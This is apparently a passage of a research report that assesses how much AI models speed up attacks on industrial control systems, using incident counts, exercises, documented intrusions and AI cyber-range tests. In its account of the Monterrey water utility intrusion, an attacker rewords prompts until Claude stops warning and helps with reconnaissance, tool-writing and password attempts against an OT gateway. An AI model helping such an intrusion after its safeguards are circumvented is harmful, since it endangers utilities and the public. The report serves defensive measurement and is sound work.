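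### Kaspersky's counts and a wrecked refrigeration system

The industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky publishes several counts, which give quite different pictures of the same three months. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarises research on attacks by spies, saboteurs and criminals, and covers roughly forty incidents according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. The team's other overview lists 163 incidents that victims confirmed in the quarter. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that malicious software or web pages turned up on a shrinking share of industrial computers, although the share with ransomware rose slightly, from 0.14% to 0.16%.

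The roundup's forty incidents come from research published between April and June, and some of the attacks happened earlier. One entry is a study of fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations. The list of confirmed incidents also includes a Swedish attack from 2025. Dividing either total by three would therefore give a monthly rate of publication, not of attacks. Most of the forty incidents are espionage or ordinary crime, and only a handful reached industrial machinery.

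One of that handful, the May 2026 sabotage of refrigeration at an Israeli food producer, is unusually informative about skill. *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, in the trade publication Cooling Post, describes the attack on two systems at the site. No malware ran on the controllers. On the older system, the intruder only changed settings, and engineers had it working again the same night. On the newer one, the intruder erased the controller's configuration and used the plant's own controls to destroy three compressors. Rebuilding that system took days.

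Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by how well the intruder understood refrigeration systems and their safety weaknesses, and contrasted this with the many recent attempts that were "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security argues that the need for process knowledge has kept destructive attacks rare. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but few hackers know which commands will ruin a compressor.

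The refrigeration case supports this argument, but ZionSiphon, the example Help Net Security contrasts with it, is weaker evidence. ZionSiphon was malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It deleted itself because of a mistake in the code that checked whether it was in Israel, and understanding desalination would not have prevented that mistake. Several of its industrial functions were also unfinished, which may mean the developers didn't know how to write them or that researchers had found an early version.

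For the refrigeration attack, we have a measure of the damage and an inferred level of skill, but no figure for the attacker's effort. The days of rebuilding were the engineers' work. Someone who had maintained such systems for a living might have planned the sabotage in an afternoon, while a hacker without that experience might have needed months. The published accounts don't mention AI, but in 2026 the intruder could have used a language model to understand the refrigeration cycle, so the case can't safely serve as a baseline for attacks without AI.

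A much larger refrigeration attack followed in October. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) reports that it affected 700 French supermarkets overnight and caused at least 15 fires. Early press reports had put the number of shops at under 400. French authorities blamed units of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that operate under the names of several invented hacker groups, including Cyber Isnaad Front, the name linked to the Israeli attack. Iran denied responsibility.

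*Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* (Cluley, 2026) puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. If that means €20 million to €90 million, the damage was roughly €30,000 to €130,000 per shop. If the same people carried out both attacks, they may have reused what they knew about refrigeration, which would make the second attack easier for reasons unrelated to AI. It is also unclear whether the Waterfall count for 2026 should include the French attack, because the count's rule covers building automation but excludes department store chains.

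### Attacks that were already cheap

Attackers can cause some physical effects with very little skill. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* describes a campaign that began by 22 November 2023 against Israeli-made Unitronics controllers, many of them at water utilities. The attackers, whom the US government linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, got in through default passwords and left a political message on the screens. According to Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, they also reportedly shut down a pump that supplied drinking water from the Aliquippa plant in Pennsylvania to two townships. Secureworks judged that the attackers probably took whatever victims they could find.

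In 2025 hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through control equipment exposed to the internet, and the dam operated incorrectly for several hours. Ginter and colleagues describe the method as apparently "low tech". Nobody has published how many hours of work this attack or the Unitronics campaign took, but a single amateur working for several days, RAND's lowest level, would be able to use the methods of either.

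AI can't save much work on attacks that already take so little. If a beginner needs ten hours to find and disrupt one exposed device, AI can save at most ten hours on that device. But it may also help the same person attack hundreds of devices, or understand what each one controls. A good baseline for these attacks would therefore record the hours spent, the number of devices tried and the effects achieved.

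A simple method doesn't prove that the attacker was unskilled. Secureworks called the group behind the Unitronics campaign hacktivists, but American and French authorities tie it to the Iranian state. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, reported that Danish military intelligence had attributed the 2024 attack on a Danish waterworks to the pro-Russian group Z-Pentest. Denmark blamed Russia for this attack and one other. If state personnel helped, we can't judge from even a crude attack what a lone amateur could have managed.

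Help from other people is also easy to overlook. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes with radio equipment bought online. According to Kaspersky's overview, an accomplice supplied some of the technical details of the railway's radio system, which had been in service for 19 years. Counting only the student's hours would leave out the accomplice's knowledge, which could well have been the hardest part to obtain.

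Kempinski and colleagues' research on low-skilled attackers offers a larger sample, in which 18 of 47 attacks (38%) needed no specialist knowledge. But they dropped another 101 attacks for lack of detail, and the result depends heavily on those cases. The share would fall to 12% (18 of 148) if all of them had needed specialist knowledge, and rise to 80% (119 of 148) if none had.

Insiders carried out six of the 18 attacks, all between 2007 and 2011, and five of the six insiders worked in IT. These attacks are a poor comparison for an outsider with a chatbot, since an employee may already have a password or a key to the building. Kempinski and colleagues also searched three underground markets and found few tools made for industrial targets, but sellers were offering access to industrial organisations. The prices of these offers would be among the few direct measures of what it costs to skip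 the first stage of an attack.

### Exercises in which someone can record the hours

An exercise can measure how long each person spends on each stage of an attack, a figure that a baseline needs and every real case lacks. Its organisers can choose people of known experience, give them a defined target and log the time spent on breaking in, learning the process, building tools and testing separately. They can also record failures, so that the baseline includes the chance of success as well as the time.

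Exercises by government red teams, groups of security specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, come closest to a real intrusion. In 2022 CISA's red team tested a large American infrastructure organisation with several sites and moved between them without the defenders noticing. A second login check kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the assessment ended before the team could carry out its plan to reach another. The public account does not give person-hours that could serve as a baseline, and the team did not try to disrupt a physical process.

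Teams often run out of time in exercises, and an analyst who ignores unfinished attempts will set the baseline time too low. Suppose ten teams get 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 25 and 35 hours, and six don't finish. The successful teams took 22.5 hours on average. But all ten teams together worked for 330 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the estimated average time to succeed is 330/4, or 82.5 hours, nearly four times as long. Statisticians call the unfinished attempts censored observations, because the analyst knows only that success would have taken more than 40 hours.

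In the Aurora test of 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used digital commands to wreck a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. The attack lasted about three minutes, including pauses to assess the damage, and the program behind it reportedly had only about thirty lines. Neither figure is a useful measure of effort, because working out which commands would break the generator required people who understood electrical machinery. Although the test is good evidence that such damage was possible without AI, it gives little indication of how much effort an outsider would have needed.

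Academic researchers have published many attacks on PLCs since Stuxnet. In 2017, for example, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated ransomware that took control of PLCs in a simulated water treatment plant. These papers usually explain the equipment and show that the attack works, but they seldom give the hours spent on failed ideas or on learning how the controllers behave. Failed projects are also underreported, because a student who spends six months on a controller and finds nothing is unlikely to publish. Laboratories could fix much of this with little effort by recording hours and publishing the totals for each stage, without publishing the attacks.

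Competition times often leave out preparation. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with an industrial edition, entrants have minutes to demonstrate an attack that they may have prepared for weeks or months. Using those minutes as the measure of human effort would make almost any AI look slow. The prizes may be more informative. In 2022 the industrial edition paid $400,000 for 26 previously unknown flaws, or about $15,000 each. This is a rough estimate of the money needed to get specialists to find and hand over one flaw, though some also compete for the reputation, and an attack requires more than a flaw.

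Contests on a working testbed give better figures. The Singapore University of Technology and Design has let teams attack a small water treatment plant for a few hours while researchers tried out their detection systems. If organizers also recorded the hours teams spent preparing, a contest like that could measure effort, success and physical effect together.

### Why effort logs may be the best baseline

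Effort logs from exercises are probably the best available baseline for the time and skill an attack takes, even though the exercises are artificial. The logs record hours directly, and the exercises can include beginners as well as experts. Organizers can also repeat an exercise the next year with the same people and updated equipment, which is impossible with a real attack such as the one on Lviv.

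Exercises are easier than real attacks in several ways, so the hours in their logs will usually underestimate how long a real attack would take. Participants often start with access and documents that a criminal would have to steal. Most don't have to hide their identity, and many face no live defenders. Participants also don't risk prison, and a mistake means only losing a few points or replacing a part. Safety rules can add time, however, for example if a red team has to ask permission before every risky step.

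Giving both groups the same simplified task doesn't fully solve this, because Amdahl's law applies to the omitted work too. If a task takes 200 hours without AI and 50 with it, the exercise shows an uplift of 4. If a real attack needs another 450 hours to gain access and stay hidden, and AI doesn't speed up that work, the real uplift is 650/500, or 1.3. The exercise would understate uplift only if AI sped up the omitted work more than the recorded work. Organisers can narrow the gap by adding an office network to break into and a defending team, and by charging participants for the equipment they ruin.

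Exercises can't be used to estimate how often real attacks happen, because the organisers decide how often attacks occur in them. They also can't be used to measure how much a real shutdown costs a town or a company. A baseline for overall risk therefore has to take different quantities from different sources.

| Source | Size | What it can inform | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginter and colleagues | 76 attacks in 2024, 57 in 2025 | Frequency; some damage | Mixes ransomware, sabotage and jamming |
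| Kaspersky ICS CERT, research roundup | About 40 incidents in one quarter | Skill, in a few detailed cases | Follows publication dates, not attack dates |
| Kaspersky ICS CERT, confirmed incidents | 163 in the same quarter | Frequency of disclosure; some damage | Many incidents have no physical effect |
| Ransomware that stops production | Most of the Waterfall count | Damage; frequency | Needs no process knowledge |
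| Attacks on exposed devices | A few well-described cases | Minimum skill | Number of failed attempts unknown |
| Kempinski and colleagues | 47 assessable attacks out of 190 | Skill | Too little detail on 101 others |
| Government red teams | One organisation at a time | Effort and skill for the intrusion | Hours rarely public; no physical damage |
| Aurora test | One generator | Physical damage that is possible | No usable figure for preparation |
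| Academic PLC studies | Many, usually on small testbeds | Skill; effort if the authors log it | Failures and hours seldom published |
| Timed competitions | A few teams per event | Effort and skill | Preparation often left out |

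## Real intrusions in which attackers used AI

Old cases and exercises can at best show how much work an attack takes without AI. Investigators have now found or inferred that attackers used language models in a few real intrusions, which can help show how much work an attack takes with AI. For each one, an analyst has to ask what the same attacker would have done without the model. The best-documented case with an industrial target is a break-in at a Mexican water utility, where the intruder tried and failed to reach the control systems.

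### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*, the startup Gambit Security discovered the campaign because the attacker had left logs of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, accessible online. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit announced its findings on 24 February and published a technical report on 10 April.

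Gambit asked Dragos to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a review of more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the industrial systems. It hadn't been told to look for industrial equipment, but it correctly identified the server as a gateway to those systems and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the control systems, and concluded that current AI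 models don't give attackers any new capability specific to industrial systems.

This attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and, without AI, might well have stolen the office data and left. If so, AI raised the chance of an attempt on the control systems from close to zero to certainty. But a human intruder without AI might also have noticed the same login page, looked up the product and tried a few passwords. The attempt failed, so there is no sign in this case that AI raised the chance of success.

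AI could still lead to many more successful attacks on OT by pointing ordinary intruders towards it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* notes that far more attackers work against office systems than against industrial ones. Suppose, to invent some figures, that intruders get into the office networks of 1,000 utilities a year, and 1% of them then try the control systems, with a 2% chance of success. That makes 10 attempts a year and one success every five years. If AI leads 10% of them to try, there will be 100 attempts and two successes a year, a tenfold rise even though no attempt has become easier.

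One case can't show how often AI models identify a gateway or how often intruders follow their suggestions. Dragos became involved because a water utility was among the victims, and nobody has counted the networks where a model failed to identify a gateway or the intruder ignored its suggestion.

The attacker's skill is uncertain too. *AI in the Breach* states that the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems, while the page introducing the full report states that the attacker had none. The first claim is safer, because someone who lets an AI model do the work has little chance to show what they know. If the attacker did know industrial systems, AI only saved them time.

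### "Days or weeks" into hours

Dragos also judged that AI had compressed "days or weeks of tooling development into hours". The "days or weeks" is an analyst's estimate, and Dragos did not time anyone doing the work without AI. The artefacts are better evidence of how long the work took with AI. For example, the attacker turned a basic version of the program used to control compromised computers into a fully working one within two days.

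The estimate is also too vague to give a useful ratio. "Days or weeks" could mean from two working days (16 hours) to three working weeks (120 hours), and "hours" could mean from two to eight. The uplift in time would then be between a factor of 2 and a factor of 60.

The length of the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line script, would be a poor basis for a baseline. At 50 finished lines a day, a programmer would need 340 days, or 2,720 hours, to write it. But an attacker without AI would hardly have spent that long, because the script's 49 modules used publicly known techniques and free hacking tools already do much of the same work. Suppose the attacker would have needed 20 hours to adapt existing tools and needed 5 hours with Claude. The uplift would then be a factor of 4, while a baseline from the line count would give 544.

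*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, concluded that AI makes OT easier to attack by quickly putting existing techniques to use, not "by introducing new tradecraft (yet)", and that this shortens the time between a break-in and a potential effect on operations. The evidence from Monterrey supports only the narrower claim that AI shortened the time between the break-in and the first attempt to reach the control systems. The attacker never got far enough to need process knowledge, so the case doesn't show how much AI helps with that part of an attack.

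Dragos sells monitoring, so its estimate again calls for some caution. But the company also warned that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated what AI-driven attackers can do to infrastructure, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably have left out.

### The Siemens advisory

In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published advisory AA26-231A about attackers who are using AI-generated scripts to target Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The agencies wrote that the attackers find exposed controllers with internet scanning services, get in through default or weak passwords, and read and write data on the devices. They disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are probably testing their methods and studying their targets to prepare for later disruption.

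The advisory gives no evidence that AI wrote the scripts, such as a code sample, a conversation log or a finding from an AI company, and it doesn't explain how the agencies reached their conclusion. They may have good evidence that they can't publish. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether AI wrote whole programs or only tidied up a few functions, and that could make a large difference to how much AI helped the attackers.

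The advisory warns that intrusions "could" lead to equipment damage, safety incidents and long shutdowns, but it doesn't report that any of these has happened. It also omits the number of victims, the dates of the activity and the attackers' identity. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, wrote that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not reply before publication. SecurityWeek quoted at length the agencies' claim that AI reduces the expertise and time attackers need, but coverage like this spreads the claim without adding evidence for it.

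How much AI helped these attackers depends on how well they can program. The scripts rely on a free software library for communicating with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could have written something similar by hand, perhaps in a few days, and AI would have saved them a little time. Someone who can't program would have had to find a ready-made tool or a helper, so AI might have determined whether they attacked at all.

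Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, takes the second view. He told Greig that AI now lets people turn a published flaw into a working script that they could not have written themselves. He also called the activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and argued that the second half takes little effort after the first. His claim about the second half is plausible for crude disruption, such as stopping a pump, but much less so for damage of a chosen kind, because an attacker who can read a controller's data may still not know enough about the physical process.

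### Similar attacks with no known use of AI

The FBI's advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers, AA26-097A, describes intrusions into similar equipment and does not mention AI. The agencies published it in April 2026 and updated it in July. Because the targets are so similar, an analyst might be tempted to use this campaign as the comparison group without AI and the Siemens campaign as the group with it.

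| | Siemens advisory | Iran advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Not named | A group affiliated with Iran |
| Dates | Not given | Since at least March 2026 |
| Controllers | Siemens | Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others |
| Tools | AI-generated scripts | The manufacturers' own programming software |
| Furthest stage reported | Reading and writing data on controllers | Altered control programs and false readings on operators' screens |
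| Effects | Only possible ones | Disrupted controllers; operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| Number of victims | Not given | Not given for 2026 |

The Siemens advisory describes attackers who were still preparing, while the Iran advisory describes attackers who had already struck. The fact that only the campaign without AI had reported effects is therefore not evidence that AI makes attackers less successful. Neither advisory gives the number of attempts or the hours worked, so neither a success rate nor the time saved by using AI can be calculated.

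The two campaigns may not be separate. The July update added Siemens controllers to the Iranian group's targets, including a series that is also on the August list. All five agencies behind the Siemens advisory had also signed the Iran advisory, and they described the Siemens activity as part of a wider threat. They didn't name an attacker in the Siemens advisory, either because the attackers were different or because the agencies had different evidence about who was responsible.

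The Iranian group may also have used AI without anyone noticing. If a share *q* of the supposedly AI-free attackers secretly used it, and the true uplift in time is *U*, the comparison will give

(1 − *q*)*U* + *q*.

If the true uplift were 4 and half the comparison group used AI, the measured uplift would be 2.5. By 2026 language models were so widely available that *q*, the share of the comparison group using AI, could be high, and outsiders don't know its value for state-backed groups.

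Attacks on American water utilities in the summer of 2026 raise the same problem. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* describes disruption in more than 30 Minnesota communities on 26 and 27 July, though only four cities had publicly disclosed attacks. Greig wrote that dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some utilities issued boil-water notices or had to run equipment by hand. Its headline counts water systems, but its summary counts exposed controllers, and one utility can own many of them. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health.

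CISA saw a "significant increase" in attackers targeting controllers at water utilities, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. LevelBlue (2026), a security company, distinguished the wave that began in late July from the Iranian campaign, although it considered the two closely related. It concluded that legitimate engineering tools, public technical knowledge and insecure settings can be enough to disrupt a utility, so the increase could have happened without AI.

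Some press coverage nevertheless connected the attacks with AI. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) appeared six days after the Siemens advisory, under the headline "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities." A reader could easily conclude that AI caused the summer's disruption, although the Iran advisory, which reported disruption, did not report any use of AI. The Siemens advisory did report AI use, but no disruption.

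### One group in 2023 and 2026

Following the same group over time avoids comparing different attackers. The FBI's advisory does not name the Iranian group behind the 2026 intrusions. However, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, identifies it as CyberAv3ngers, which also carried out the Unitronics campaign of 2023.

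IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) contrasts the political messages of 2023 with the group's recent interference in the programs that control physical processes. The change is smaller than this contrast suggests, because the 2023 attackers were already doing more than defacing screens. According to the FBI, they compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the controllers' legitimate programs with malicious ones.

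Their work in 2026 does look more skilful. At one American site, the attackers installed a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that maintained safe conditions. They had copied the controllers' programs before changing them, so they could have studied the copies. A language model could have helped them understand those programs, but so could an engineer, and the public evidence does not show which they used. The group also had more than two years to practise between the campaigns, so any AI uplift calculated by comparing the two would include the effect of its added experience.

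The group's preparation time is also hard to interpret. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes a network of more than 65 rented servers, many of them equipped with ordinary engineering software. The 18 months run from January 2025 to July 2026, which includes several months of attacks. The first disruption came in or before March 2026, so preparation lasted about 14 months if it began in January 2025, or 26 months if it began in January 2024, when the group already controlled one of its internet addresses.

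Both figures measure something different from the hours that AI took to build tools in Monterrey, though both are far larger. Renting a server for a year takes little work. The group's few precisely dated actions include a scan of 16 organisations on a single day in November 2025 and ten days of contact with industrial networks in March 2026. The Monterrey attacker never altered a controller.

### How AI use comes to light

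Attackers have no reason to announce that they used AI, so the known cases are those that someone else discovered. In the Mexican campaign, the attacker left the evidence exposed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts this with a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service had detected. Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check, and some independent researchers disputed its account.

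Investigators may also infer AI use from the attackers' files and behaviour. Unit 42 describes two Latin American campaigns of this kind. One hit a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and also targeted municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The intruders struggled to collect data and went through a series of numbered scripts, each correcting problems in the last. Unit 42 considered this trial and error consistent with the use of a language model. It also found a chat interface for such models on a server the attackers used, which is much stronger evidence. Its account describes data theft but no interference with water equipment.

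Numbered scripts alone are weak evidence of AI use, because people without AI also fix their programs one version at a time. Suppose 90% of attackers who use AI leave numbered scripts, and 50% of those who don't. An investigator who starts with a 50% probability of AI use should raise it only to 64% (0.45/0.70) after seeing the scripts.

The second campaign, against Brazilian financial organisations, shows that such a trail can also mislead about speed. The attackers tried to install nine versions of one tool within two hours, but researchers had already found different versions of the tool in earlier campaigns, so at least some of them existed beforehand. The timing is therefore not evidence that AI helped the attackers produce a new version every 13 minutes.

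Careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases. Unit 42 observed that the people behind the Mexican transport campaign left their own server unsecured, and it expects such mistakes to remain the most reliable way to track less experienced attackers who adopt AI. A careful group can hide its logs and run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no AI company can monitor how the model is used.

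In an invented example, 50 careless and 50 careful attackers use AI, which makes the careless ones 8 times as fast and the careful ones twice as fast. The true average uplift is 5. If investigators discover AI use by 20% of the careless attackers and 2% of the careful ones, they will know of 10 careless attackers and 1 careful one, and will overestimate the average uplift at about 7.5. They would underestimate it if skilled attackers got more out of AI than beginners do, which is quite possible, since skilled attackers can give it better instructions and notice its mistakes.

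Success rates are biased in a similar way. An AI company that detects an attack can close the attacker's account, so the cases it reports will include many that it cut short. Attacks that the company missed may have gone further, and investigators may record them as ordinary intrusions. The Mexican attacks had progressed far before anyone intervened. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

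As with attacks in general, better detection could also create a false trend. If investigators start routinely checking for AI use, the number of known cases will rise even if attackers use AI no more than before.

### Hour-by-hour evidence of effort

Conversation logs are a direct record of the attacker at work, which none of the reconstructed cases from Stuxnet to FrostyGoop provided. Check Point Research reports that a single operator in the Mexican campaign sent 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. If the logs include times, investigators can see when the operator started, stopped and got stuck.

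The totals alone allow a rough estimate of how long the operator spent working with the AI models. If each prompt took two to five minutes to write, including the time to read the answer, the 1,088 prompts took between 36 and 91 hours. That is about one to two ordinary working weeks, in a campaign that lasted about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. The time per prompt is a guess, but it could be measured from the timestamps in the logs.

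A log of the attacker's AI sessions will still omit some of the work. Expert Insights reports that AI-assisted workflows generated about 75% of the commands run on the victims' systems, so the attacker must have produced the rest in other ways. Reading stolen files, renting servers and planning the next target may also leave no prompts. The logged time is therefore a minimum for the attacker's total hours, unless the attacker left sessions open while doing something else.

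The logs also show that using AI added work for the attacker. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), a separate analysis of data from the attacker's servers, found that the attacker repeatedly reworded prompts and tried to get around Claude's safeguards. According to the report that Schneier quotes, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied. Any measure of the attacker's time with AI should include the time spent persuading Claude, because an attacker using ordinary tools would not have needed to do this.

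A log is less reliable as evidence of results. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. The denials may be wrong, but an AI model's statement that a command worked does not prove that it did, so investigators also need evidence from the victim's systems. Accounts also differ on the number of victims. Check Point Research counts nine government agencies, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations and the water utility. The estimate of 36 to 91 hours works out to 4 to 10 hours per victim on the first count and 3 to 8 on the second.

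Logs can also help estimate an attacker's skill, since the attacker's questions reveal some of what they don't know. Someone who asks what an industrial gateway does probably hasn't worked with one before. Someone who gives precise instructions and corrects the model's errors could probably have done much of the work alone, so AI would mainly save them time.

A log can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers could estimate this by choosing tasks from the log, rebuilding them on a test network and asking people of similar skill to do them with ordinary tools. The volunteers should be free to choose their own methods, because copying the attacker's 17,000-line script by hand would inflate the baseline again. AI companies could add to the data by publishing how many hours banned attackers spent on each stage, without releasing the prompts or the code.

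## Controlled tests of AI on industrial attack tasks

In a controlled test, researchers fix the target, the starting point and the definition of success in advance, and they can time every stage. Tests are therefore the most direct evidence of how long an attack takes with AI. Measuring how much AI helps attackers also requires a comparison group without AI, but several well-known tests on industrial targets use only an estimate instead, and some have no human comparison.

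### Three hours instead of "multiple weeks"

One of the largest reported time savings comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. In summer 2025, its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to re-enact a known attack on a realistic model of a water treatment plant, which PNNL operates for CISA. Defenders use such re-enactments, called adversary emulation, to check their protections against an attack. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from "multiple weeks" to three hours.

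If PNNL meant 40-hour working weeks, two weeks are 80 hours and four are 160, which implies a ratio of about 27 or 53. If it meant calendar weeks, two weeks are 336 hours and the ratio is 112. None of these ratios measures how much AI helps an attacker.

PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that a defender types a description of a known attack into ALOHA, the laboratory's system, which works out the individual steps and runs them. A real attacker has no such description and has to find a way through the network and work out what will happen to the physical process.

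The three hours also don't include the time PNNL's researchers spent building some of the tools in advance. If building the system took a hypothetical 1,000 hours and each reconstruction saved 77 hours, PNNL would have to reconstruct 13 attacks to save any time overall. Claude did contribute more than speed, though, because when one of the prepared tools failed, it found another known method that achieved the same result.

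The human figure is an estimate, since nobody timed a person rebuilding the same attack. Kristopher Willis of PNNL gave a somewhat firmer comparison in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. He said that someone took 20 to 30 days a few years ago to rebuild the attacks in a criminal group's leaked ransomware manual, and that ALOHA needs about an hour. Assuming eight-hour days, ALOHA is roughly 160 to 240 times as fast. But Willis was recalling another person's work, and the manual dealt with ransomware, not industrial processes.

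A remark by Loc Truong, who leads the project, suggests a much lower ratio for part of the work. Truong told PNNL that one small action might take a person several minutes. The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps. At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a little over eight hours, less than three times as long as ALOHA needed. Most of the "multiple weeks" must therefore be spent finding, adapting and repairing tools. An attacker whose tools already worked would save far less time than PNNL's headline figure implies.

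### What Cooling Tower measured

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI models carry out attacks and researchers score the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built one with an industrial target, called Cooling Tower. It simulates a seven-step attack, which Slashdot describes as an attempt to disrupt a power plant's control software. AISI's other early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

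In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so records that identify models only by name could list a failure and a success under the same entry.

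With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the earlier version had failed ten times out of ten, a gap of three successes would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The later result shows that a model can complete the range, which was unknown in April.

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours, but it gave no such estimate for Cooling Tower in its reports of these results. The steps in the two ranges almost certainly differ in difficulty, because Mythos Preview had solved the longer range while failing the shorter one. Scaling by the number of steps would therefore give a poor estimate (about 4.4 hours for Cooling Tower). Without a human time or success rate, the Cooling Tower result can't be used to measure uplift.

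It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from the industrial part. Both models that failed in the spring got stuck in the ordinary office systems that stood between them and the controls. Their failure was therefore no evidence that they lacked OT skill, because they never had a chance to show any. Success requires completing both parts, and its probability is

P(office part) × P(industrial part, once reached).

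If the product is 30%, the second factor could be anything from 30% to 100%. AISI could measure the two factors separately by starting some attempts inside the control network.

AISI's early ranges make attacks easier in other ways. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. An intruder in a real plant might complete the same seven steps much more slowly to avoid discovery, or get caught after three.

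The newest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy, which is a company network despite its name. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts its fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

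Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Office systems stopped the models in Cooling Tower in April, so a model this good at breaking into company networks would probably do much better in Cooling Tower now. The evidence for its skill with industrial controls is only indirect.

AISI's most careful human comparison comes from a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to the model that PNNL used, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process.

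Yet PNNL's older model completed a job that supposedly takes weeks. The two findings are compatible because a long attack can consist of many short tasks. PNNL supplied some of the tools and the plan that linked the tasks, and its system automatically retried failed steps. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI unless we also know how much of it the researchers did beforehand.

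### Fast results with nothing to compare them to

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported tests of AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

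A real intrusion can't supply the missing comparison. FireEye reported that Triton's intruders took almost a year to reach the computer used to program the safety system. They may have spent most of that time hiding and waiting, so dividing a year by 16 minutes to get a speed-up of about 33,000 would be meaningless.

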